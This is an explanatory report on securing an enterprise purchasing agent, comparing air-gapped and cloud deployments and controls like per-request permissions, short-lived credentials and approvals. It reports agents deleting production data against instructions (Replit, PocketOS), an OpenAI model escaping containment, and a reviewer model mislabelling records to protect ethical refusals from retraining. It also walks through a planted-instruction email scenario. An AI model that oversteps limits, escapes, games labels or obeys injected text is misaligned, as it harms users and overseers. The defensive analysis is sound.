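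The number of faulty orders that go out depends partly on how often buyers check citations, which one incident can't establish. Suppose the agent drafts 50 orders a day, one in a hundred contains an error that the cited source would reveal, and buyers open the source for one order in five. About two faulty orders would then go out unchecked in a five-day week. The company can measure how often its own buyers catch such errors by putting a few deliberately wrong citations into practice drafts.

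Opening every cited source would still not expose a slanted recommendation, because the agent can leave sources out. If four firms have quoted for a bearing, the agent can omit the cheapest quotation, cite the other three correctly and recommend the cheapest of those. To notice the omission, the buyer would have to repeat the search, which is the work the company installed the agent to save. A planted instruction, a backdoor or an ordinary search failure could each produce this result, and the comparison would look the same to the buyer in every case.

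### Treating the model as an insider

Security departments already deal with people who have legitimate access and might misuse it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat advanced models the same way, whether open-weight or closed, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He doesn't assume that the models are malicious.

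Nadella argues that engineers could trace a fault in conventional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's answer to particular training data or parameters. He concludes that a provider's assurances don't relieve the company using the model of responsibility. He wants companies to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", which means that controls outside the model decide what it may read and do. He also wants them to assume from the start that the model is compromised, and to keep records that let them reconstruct an outcome without relying on the model's account. The essay offers no measurements, and Nadella heads a company that sells both AI and security software, but the accidents at Replit and PocketOS support his argument. In both, the agent did something it had been instructed not to do, and nothing outside the model enforced the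 instructions.

Nadella also recommends using models to test and check one another, while warning that this can leave one opaque model watching another. Lynch and colleagues found a further problem when they asked models to label records in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it mislabelled the same records 16.7 per cent of the time. A stricter definition of the label cut the first figure to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to give a valid label. The researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to care about, such as mass surveillance, and routine records such as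 purchase orders would seldom raise similar concerns. Still, a company that uses a second model as a reviewer would do well not to tell it the consequences of its verdict.

The comparison with employees has limits. Abdelwahab points out that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. People also tend to stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, while an agent often carries on and may make things worse. The PocketOS case fits this description, although Railway had failings of its own. An employee who found a stray credential would probably have hesitated before using it to delete a storage volume, and would have taken longer than the agent's nine seconds.

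Employers also rely on the fear of dismissal or prosecution to deter staff, but these threats have no obvious effect on an agent. Employers can't place much confidence in an agent's answers when they question it afterwards, either. Crane published the PocketOS agent's explanation as a written confession. According to that explanation, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches how the model reached the decision.

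Replacing the agent with another copy of the same model would achieve little. If forty buyers all use the same agent, a misleading quotation that fools it once may fool it for all of them. Buyers who judge quotations themselves have different weaknesses, so a quotation that fools one may not fool the next.

In other respects, an agent is easier to supervise than a person. The parts maker can test a copy of the agent on a thousand purchasing decisions with invented contracts before giving it real ones. If the agent makes a bad decision, the company can replay it with one fact changed to see whether that fact affected the outcome. The company can also record every file the agent opens, which few employees would tolerate.

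## What does isolation cost in capability, updates and outside monitoring?

The parts maker can't run most of the best models behind an air gap, because their developers don't give customers copies. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of hosted and local models, notes that customers can reach Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 only through a provider's cloud. Google's air-gapped Gemini is an exception. Otherwise the parts maker has to choose an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among these in early December 2026, and Amazon Ergo first among the American ones.

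### How far the open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and hosted models as a lag, the time between a hosted model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka calculated this lag from a broad index of test results. *Open-weight models*, a collection of such measurements by the research group Epoch AI, covers both general ability and hacking skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

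| Measured by | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
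| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag is longer on tests whose questions are unpublished. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On a public set of programming problems, the model scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private set that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78 per cent. The gap to Claude Opus 4.8 widened less, from 12 points to 19. Public questions may be in the models' training data, which would raise scores without making the models more useful. The parts maker's contracts are also private, so it should plan on the longer estimates.

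A disconnected site also falls further behind the longer it keeps the same model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. If the parts maker had installed it on 4 November and kept it for a year, the company would then be about 14 months behind.

Limited hardware can widen the gap further. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the format CAISI used for GLM-5.2, they would fill 14 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors, not counting the memory needed to process documents. *PowerDAG* (2026), a study of agents that analyse electricity grids, used two H100s for its open-weight models. The largest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scores 17 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, about twice the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models. Because gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025, newer small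 models have probably narrowed the difference. Epoch AI estimated that month that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year.

Few independent figures exist for the full cost of running an agent on site. AISI reports that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices for hosted models. Those prices don't show what the parts maker would spend on its own machines, electricity and administrators, or on processors that sit idle at night.

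### Reading documents with an older model

The lag may not matter for much of a purchasing agent's work. Microsoft's retrieval agent answered 92 per cent of the FinanceBench questions with GPT-5-mini, which scores 145.6 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The index measures general ability rather than retrieval, but a company can very likely download a model that can find a cancellation fee.

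Open-weight models' lag behind closed models should be more noticeable on long tasks. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models become able to handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed models do, and that both kinds can handle shorter tasks. Mozilla favours open models, but it based the estimate on METR's data.

Improving the documents may help more than improving the model. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested locally run open-weight models on preparing data from long-running population studies. The models reproduced human experts' work reasonably well, and the researchers expect clearer descriptions of the data to bring larger gains than changes to the models alone. In *PowerDAG*, even the smaller models benefited when the software retrieved worked examples.

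However, *PowerDAG* searched for those examples with a Google embedding model, which had given the best retrieval results in its tests. A company that can't run the best embedding model inside its isolated network may lose accuracy before the language model sees any text. It also can't quickly try another language model when the first one keeps inventing clauses. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a talk about an air-gapped defence system, lists "hallucination you can't fix by swapping an API" among the difficulties.

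### Resistance to injected text

The gap can be much wider when documents contain hostile instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on invented documents containing planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 84 to 90 per cent of the time against three open-weight models, 56 per cent against GPT-4o and 11 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison is unfair to open-weight models in general, because these three had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were much older than Sonnet 5. But a company with little hardware might well choose a model of that size.

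A small model isn't always more vulnerable to injection, however. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of injection tests, attackers compromised agents using GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs and those using the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4 per cent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives the full results of the hijacking contest that CAISI described. Attacks succeeded between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time across the 13 models, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

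Tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. F5, which sells security products, gave it 46.6 on its own scale, compared with 81.1 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 93.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5's scale combines injection with jailbreaks, in which users get a model to give harmful answers, so a model that resisted hostile emails could still score badly if its users could jailbreak it. The parts maker needs to know which of the two a test measured, because anyone can email the company but only its staff can question the agent.

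### From a published flaw to an installed fix

A hosted provider can fix its service without its customers doing anything. With an air-gapped system, staff have to bring in every fix themselves. Suppose a developer publishes a fix for the library that opens suppliers' PDF files. Somebody at the parts maker has to see the notice on a connected computer and know that the isolated system uses that library. They then have to download the fix, check its signature, pass it through the transfer station and carry it in.

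An administrator then tries the fix on a spare copy of the system. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that security teams often test fixes this way to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. The parts maker may therefore wait for a weekend, when the buyers can do without the agent. After installation, someone still has to confirm that every machine runs the new version.

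If the company brings in updates once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average before anyone carries it across. With ten more days for testing and installation, the average delay is 25 days. The average number of known flaws that remain open is the rate at which fixes appear multiplied by the delay:

open flaws = fixes per year × delay in days / 365

With 60 relevant fixes a year, about four flaws would be unpatched at any time. If the company brought in updates only once a quarter, the average delay would be about 55 days and the number would rise to nine.

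A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can now make much better use of the delay until it is installed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In the paper's tests at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws and 8 of 21 Windows flaws, the first in just under an hour.

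Anthropic initially restricted access to that model, but attackers no longer need it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 broke into six Firefox releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack took no more than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, although the whole project cost over $100,000. A similar effort against Chrome failed. Digital Today, citing Google's M-Trends 2026 report, says that real attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, 20 hours after its disclosure.

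Few connected companies could install a fix that quickly either. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's automatic update service for Windows fleets as an example of fairly fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and it does not force them to restart until day 11.

An air gap also makes many unpatched flaws less dangerous, because an attacker on the internet can't reach them. It gives less protection when the flaw is in software that opens suppliers' files. It also gives less protection against the Windows flaws in Anthropic's tests, each of which lets someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. A dishonest employee or malware from a USB drive could use such a flaw. The parts maker should bring in fixes for both kinds of flaw without waiting for the monthly delivery.

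Other parts of the system go out of date even if their code has no flaws. Malicious text that fools the model will keep working until somebody replaces or retrains the model, and attackers can share that text. A filter for injected text may miss wordings invented after its last update. If staff refresh the index once a month, the agent may cite a price that the supplier changed three weeks ago. These problems can combine, as when an old filter lets a new attack through to an old model that follows it. None of them produces an error message, so the system can appear to work normally while the risk grows.

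### When a delay helps

Delaying updates can protect a company from a faulty one. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it within about an hour and a half, so a company that installed updates a day late would have avoided it. Some faults take longer to surface, but this case supports a delay of days rather than a month.

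A company can also keep using a model that works. AISI lists this as a benefit of open-weight models, since no provider can change or retire them once they are in use. The parts maker can test a new model on a hundred of its own purchasing questions and keep the old one if the answers get worse. A customer of a hosted service may have to switch when the provider retires a model, even if the replacement is worse at reading contracts.

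### What the provider no longer does

AISI also lists measures that developers can take only while they control access to a model: monitoring its use, running classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests or answers), banning users, improving safeguards as people find weaknesses, and withdrawing the model. These measures protect the public from a provider's customers and can also protect a company from its own staff.

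A dishonest employee could use the parts maker's model to attack the company. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, though the network had no active defenders. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI gave it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, but CAISI makes the more basic point that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. The parts maker would have to watch for such misuse itself.

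A provider can also notice an attack that any single customer would probably miss. Suppose an attacker sends the same hostile email to 300 companies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of spotting it. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one company spots it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A provider that serves all 300 can then block the email for everyone. An isolated company has only its own 1 per cent chance, unless it hears about the attack from others and brings in a defence.

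A provider that discovers a serious fault in a hosted model can also withdraw it from every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, so the parts maker would have to find the warning itself. If something went wrong, the company would also have to investigate without the provider's records, or send its own logs out.

Much of this help requires the provider to process the customer's prompts. The parts maker isolated its agent partly to keep its contract terms away from a provider, so it can't get that help without risking exposure of those terms.

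### OpenAI's argument for cloud-only deployment

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified US military networks on the condition that it would run them in the cloud. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on written usage policies to prevent misuse in national security work.

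OpenAI argues that a provider that runs the system can check how the customer uses it. OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and staff with security clearances stay involved. It does not install models on edge devices (equipment in the field), which it argues fully autonomous weapons would require. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms.

The post gives no figures on how often the classifiers catch a forbidden use, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in running the service. Its safeguards also mainly restrain the customer, so the parts maker, which has no plans for mass surveillance, would gain less from them than the public does. The agreement does show that cutting a system off from the internet doesn't make its owner independent of the provider, since OpenAI still controls the safeguards on the classified network.

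The Pentagon objected to a provider's control in its dispute with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that it demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful purposes", and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused the demand. The Pentagon then accepted terms from OpenAI that Tom's Hardware calls functionally identical, although OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails. The dispute was about what the customer could do with the model, not who ran it, but a customer that doesn't want a supplier to overrule it has reason to care about both.

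Researchers who handle confidential records also want independence from a provider's data policies. *Agentic coding without the cloud* argues that a model on an institution's own hardware gives them this and sends no sensitive data to outside services. The parts maker may need such a model if its customers' contracts forbid it to share their drawings with third parties. If the drawings never reach a provider, the company doesn't have to trust the provider's promise not to keep them, or worry that a court might order the provider to hand over whatever it still had.

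### Two tests of independence in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, suspects that officials misunderstood how one of the models, Claude Fable, differed from the more dangerous Mythos.

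A company whose agent relied on either model lost it for 19 days and could do nothing to get it back. It could have switched to an older model or another provider, but it would have needed to test its agent with the replacement first. A downloaded model would have kept working, but governments can restrict open-weight models too, and a company may then have a working model it isn't allowed to use. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

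The second test came in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators asked hosted models to help analyse the attack, which meant submitting large amounts of the attacker's code and commands. As Willison recounts, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with its own open models by the time OpenAI contacted it.

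Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right. The open-weight model clearly helped these investigators, but one successful investigation doesn't show whether such models help defenders more than attackers overall.

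Both events show the advantage of having a model that no provider can withdraw or restrict. Such a model works just as well on a connected machine, so neither event shows that a company needs an air gap. If its contracts let it send the data to an outside provider, the parts maker could rent a hosted model for everyday work and keep an open-weight one in reserve. It would need to buy the hardware, test the reserve model and train somebody to run it before anything went wrong, whereas Hugging Face, whose business is AI models, could switch during an attack.

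## Which further controls close the remaining gaps?

Whether the parts maker rents its model or runs its own, the agent can still treat a forged data sheet as genuine, open a file the buyer isn't allowed to read, or delete an irreplaceable record. Ordinary security engineering has a control for each of these risks, and most of them are older than language models.

### Instructions and enforced limits

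The cheapest control is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never change a supplier's bank details". An unwanted change happens only if the agent attempts it and nothing stops the attempt:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(system allows it, if attempted)

An instruction lowers the chance that a misleading email will get the model to attempt a change to the supplier register, but it can't eliminate that chance, because the same email may also lead the model to ignore the instruction. If the register rejects every change from the agent's account, any attempt will fail as long as that rule works, whatever the model does.

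OpenAI describes a coding agent that, while fixing a bug, finds instructions in the code to install an unapproved library and switch off a security test. If the repository's rules block both changes, the agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach the live product. OpenAI treats review of the agent's actions by a second model as an advisory check, and advises companies never to rely on such a check alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

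However, a rule covers only what somebody thought to write down. It can cap an order at €50,000, but deciding whether the factory needs the bearings takes judgement. Instructions still help with such decisions, and they reduce how often the agent attempts actions that the rules have to block.

### Where a document came from

To deal with planted and outdated documents, the parts maker can record who supplied each document, how it arrived, who approved it and which earlier document or clause it replaces. It does this before indexing the document, and software attaches the record to every passage. The retriever can then leave out the 10 per cent cancellation fee from 2023, because the record for the 2025 amendment lists that clause as replaced. The ordering software can also reject a price that appears only in unreviewed documents.

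The agent's memory, where it keeps its own notes, needs the same treatment. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) recommends validating anything from outside before it enters that memory. He co-leads work on a list of agent risks for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

The company can limit review to documents that set terms, since reviewing every email would take most of a working day. If ten contracts and amendments arrive each week and each takes 15 minutes, the review takes two and a half hours a week. Other mail stays searchable, labeled as unreviewed.

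The case for this control rests mostly on reasoning, since few researchers have tested ways to protect the document collection itself. A reviewer can miss a good forgery, and a message from a supplier's hijacked account would pass a check of its origin. But once the company learns of the hijacking, it can use the records to find and remove everything that came from that account, including any notes the agent made from it.

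### Permissions checked at every request

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all of the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

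The contract store should instead check the requesting buyer's permissions on every request. Such checks stopped every leak in Arceo and Narsing's tests and added only 19 milliseconds to a search. Confirming the user's identity took about 14 of those milliseconds, and applying the policy took less than one.

Running the agent's loop on the server, where users can't tamper with it, reduces throughput. With 25 requests at once, the permission-checked system handled 2.6 questions a second when the server ran the loop and 4.2 when the user's application did. Arceo and Narsing also warn that policies get harder to manage as roles and document types multiply.

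A permission should cover the action as well as the file. In the access system that Sharma and Grossman designed, software intercepts each of the agent's calls, works out which permissions it needs, and subtracts those the agent has:

remaining = needed − granted

The software subtracts what the agent has permission to access from what the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent needs to read the titanium contract and its amendment but has permission only for the contract, the amendment remains and the software refuses the call. It subtracts separately for each type of action, so permission to read a stock record never counts as permission to change it. Each application supplies its own method of subtraction. A cautious method may leave too much remaining, which causes needless refusals but doesn't give the agent extra access.

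Sharma and Grossman point out that this keeps the agent within its permissions but can't make it choose the right action. For example, an agent with permission to edit a calendar might delete existing meetings when asked to find room for a new one.

### Credentials that expire with the task

A senior buyer may be allowed to open thousands of files, but an agent comparing three quotations for the buyer needs only those three files. OpenAI therefore recommends giving the agent authority for one task at a time. When the buyer asks for the comparison, software creates a token that records the buyer, the agent and the purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a credential that opens only those quotations and expires soon afterwards. A separate service stores the credentials, so they never appear in the text the model reads.

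If PocketOS had issued its credentials this way, its agent would not have found, in an unrelated file, a token that could delete the live database. A short lifetime also limits what a thief can do, since a stolen credential may work for 15 minutes instead of a year. A short lifetime offers little protection against a hostile email, because the agent follows the injected instruction during the task, while the credential is still valid. In that case, the credential's narrow scope limits the damage.

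The company has to run the service that issues these credentials, and the agent stops working if the service fails. A long task may also lose access before it finishes. When a task outgrows its original scope, OpenAI advises pausing to request a new grant, which takes longer than widening the access automatically.

Stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. If an administrator only ends the task, a credential already issued to another service may still work. If the administrator only revokes the credential, work already under way may continue. The parts maker needs to be able to do both, and should practise doing so before an emergency.

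### Approval based on the order itself

The 500-tonne titanium order from the earlier example would pass every permission check, because the agent may draft titanium orders and the contract allows that quantity. So a person has to decide whether the order makes sense. The parts maker could require the production planner to approve any order for more than a year's supply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples of such actions include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.

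An approval adds little protection if the approver knows only what the agent has written. Sotiropoulos describes a finance employee who approves a fraudulent supplier payment because an assistant reports that "policy requirements were verified", although a poisoned note had influenced the check. The approval screen should therefore take the quantity, price, remarks and bank account from the order itself and show them beside the contract and last year's consumption. The software should cancel the approval if anyone changes the order afterwards.

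The agencies also suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderate-risk actions. This would be cheaper than human approval, but agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake.

If the agent drafts 50 orders a day and a second approval takes three minutes, approving them all takes two and a half hours. If only one order in ten needs a second approval, that falls to 15 minutes. A long queue also causes approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Neither the agencies nor OpenAI report how often this happens, so the parts maker would have to measure it by testing its approvers with faulty practice orders.

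OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can drive staff to less governed tools. According to Sotiropoulos, 55 per cent of employees use AI tools without their IT department's approval, although this figure doesn't show how many of them were avoiding strict controls.

### Backups the agent can't reach

PocketOS lost its ordinary backups along with its live database, so the first requirement is that the agent's account can't delete or overwrite the backups. The parts maker can give the backup system a separate account and keep one copy offline. It should also practise restoring the data, because a backup may be incomplete.

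Restoring a nightly backup can lose up to a day's work. If the stock database also records the old and new value of every change, staff can reverse the agent's changes and keep those made by buyers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a standard for Australian government bodies, similarly combines a way to stop an agent with rollback to the last known safe state.

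Small errors can go unnoticed for longer than a company keeps its backups. If the agent enters a false stock level and nobody notices for 40 days, a company that keeps backups for 30 days will have the error in every copy. Keeping one copy from each month for a year would help but take more storage. Backups cannot make a price secret again after a competitor has read it, or cancel an order that a supplier has accepted.

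### Records that connect a person, a task and an effect

After an incident, the parts maker has to find out who asked for the work, what the agent did and what changed. OpenAI's minimum record contains the person or system that started the task, the agent's identity, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result. With this record, an investigator can trace a wrong delivery from the order back to the buyer's question and the passages the agent retrieved.

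The agent must not be able to edit this record. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a dishonest employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access, so it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Agents produce long, repetitive logs, which take up storage and make the important entries hard to find. Full logs can also expose confidential passages, so OpenAI suggests logging references instead of full content where possible. The parts maker would then log each passage's number and version, and would need to keep the old versions so that an investigator could see what the agent read.

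### Updates with a way back

An update to the model, a tool or a filter can change the agent's behaviour. Sotiropoulos recommends signed components and fixed versions, which stop a tool from changing without the company's knowledge. OpenAI adds that an update may allow a read-only tool to change data, and advises companies to block the new function until its owner has reviewed it.

A valid signature doesn't show that an update works, so the parts maker should test each update on purchasing questions with known answers. The test needs to be fairly large. If a new version wrongly answers one in every hundred questions that the old version got right, a 100-question test has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 questions, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

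The company can then give the update to a few buyers first and keep the old version ready. If the update includes a new embedding model, the company has to keep the old index too, because embeddings from different models can't be compared. Reverting to the old version also restores any security flaws the update fixed, so it is only a temporary fallback.

### What the official and industry guidance recommends

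OWASP published its list of the ten main agent risks in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of the entries to real incidents. They place EchoLeak under hijacked goals and the Replit deletion under rogue agents, although missing permissions contributed at least as much to the Replit case. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. This goes further than limiting access, since an agent with access to very few files could still act on them without asking.

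NIST is working on control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) places the volume on agents last in the planned series and gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed agents as a proposed use case, and its only overlay text was an outline for predictive AI. A company that wants to install an agent now can't wait for the agent overlay.

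| Guidance | On grounding | On isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Recommended to reduce hallucination, but the agent may still draw on its training without showing it | Recommended to limit how far a failure spreads |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues for OWASP, December 2025 | Attackers can poison what the agent retrieves or remembers | One measure among several, with approvals and narrow credentials |
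| OpenAI, August 2026 | Companies should treat retrieved text as untrusted | Contains the agent, but the systems it uses must also enforce limits |
| NIST, October 2026 | No controls for agents yet | No controls for agents yet |

The three finished sets of guidance all recommend narrow access, human approval for serious actions, thorough logging and treating retrieved text as untrusted. None of them treats grounding or isolation as sufficient, and the agencies advise against relying on a single security mechanism.

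The agencies and OpenAI differ on how much to trust an agent with. The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August after an incident involving an agent. Reading negotiated prices and drafting titanium orders would be hard to describe that way. OpenAI, which sells agents, would let a company expand an agent's powers as evidence grows that the limits work. The agencies also support gradual expansion, but tell organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. If the parts maker followed the agencies' advice strictly, it would start with an agent that answers questions about published catalogues.

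### One purchasing agent, two configurations

Suppose the parts maker deploys its agent in two ways, with the same documents and model. One deployment runs in a private cloud with strong authorisation. The other runs behind an air gap, and the company has relaxed its internal controls because it considers the system safe.

| | Connected private cloud | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Mail gateway and a few approved services | None; clerks carry files |
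| What the agent can read | Files that the task needs and the buyer may open | All purchasing files, including negotiation notes |
| What it can change | Draft orders | Draft orders, stock records and supplier records |
| Who approves | A buyer for every order; a second person for very large orders, new bank details and deletions | A buyer for every order |
| Backups | Separate account, with one copy offline | Within reach of the agent's account |

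A hostile email arrives, apparently from a bearings supplier. A sentence deep in its price list instructs any AI reading it to replace the supplier's bank details and mention the highest price the company would pay. When a junior buyer asks the agent to compare bearing quotations, the retriever returns the email, and the model follows the instructions in both systems.

In the connected system, the document store blocks access to the negotiation notes because the junior buyer has no right to them. The supplier register rejects the new bank details because the task's credential doesn't cover them. Both blocked attempts appear in the log and give the security team a reason to investigate. But the agent can still read the rival quotations, which the buyer is allowed to see. Even if the company has tested its egress routes, the agent could send the quotations out within seconds through an approved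 service that has a flaw like the one in EchoLeak. It could also recommend the attacker's bearings.

In the air-gapped system, a clerk carries the email in and the transfer station finds no malware. The agent opens the notes and changes the bank details. It can't contact the attacker, so it puts the maximum price in the remarks on a draft order. The buyer checks the quantity and price but approves the order without reading the remarks. A clerk then carries the order out of the system, and the finance department pays the next invoice into the attacker's account. The air gap has prevented theft of the whole collection, but the company has lost money and revealed its maximum price, one of its most valuable figures.

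A buyer asks the agent to remove duplicate suppliers, and the agent mistakes forty separate firms for duplicates because they belong to the same parent company.

The connected agent can only propose the deletions. The person responsible for the supplier register receives the forty names with their open orders and will probably notice that the names belong to different firms. If that person approves the list without reading it, staff can restore the records from the change history or a backup.

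The air-gapped agent deletes all forty records at once, along with the contracts attached to them. If it also removes the names from the backups to complete the deletion, staff have to rebuild the records from emails and paper.

The comparison is uneven because only the connected system has the stronger controls. The parts maker could install the same controls behind an air gap, but it would have to run and update the identity, credential and approval services itself. The connected system remains exposed to outside attackers and the cloud provider, however well the company controls the agent. It also can't hold drawings that customer contracts forbid the company to share.
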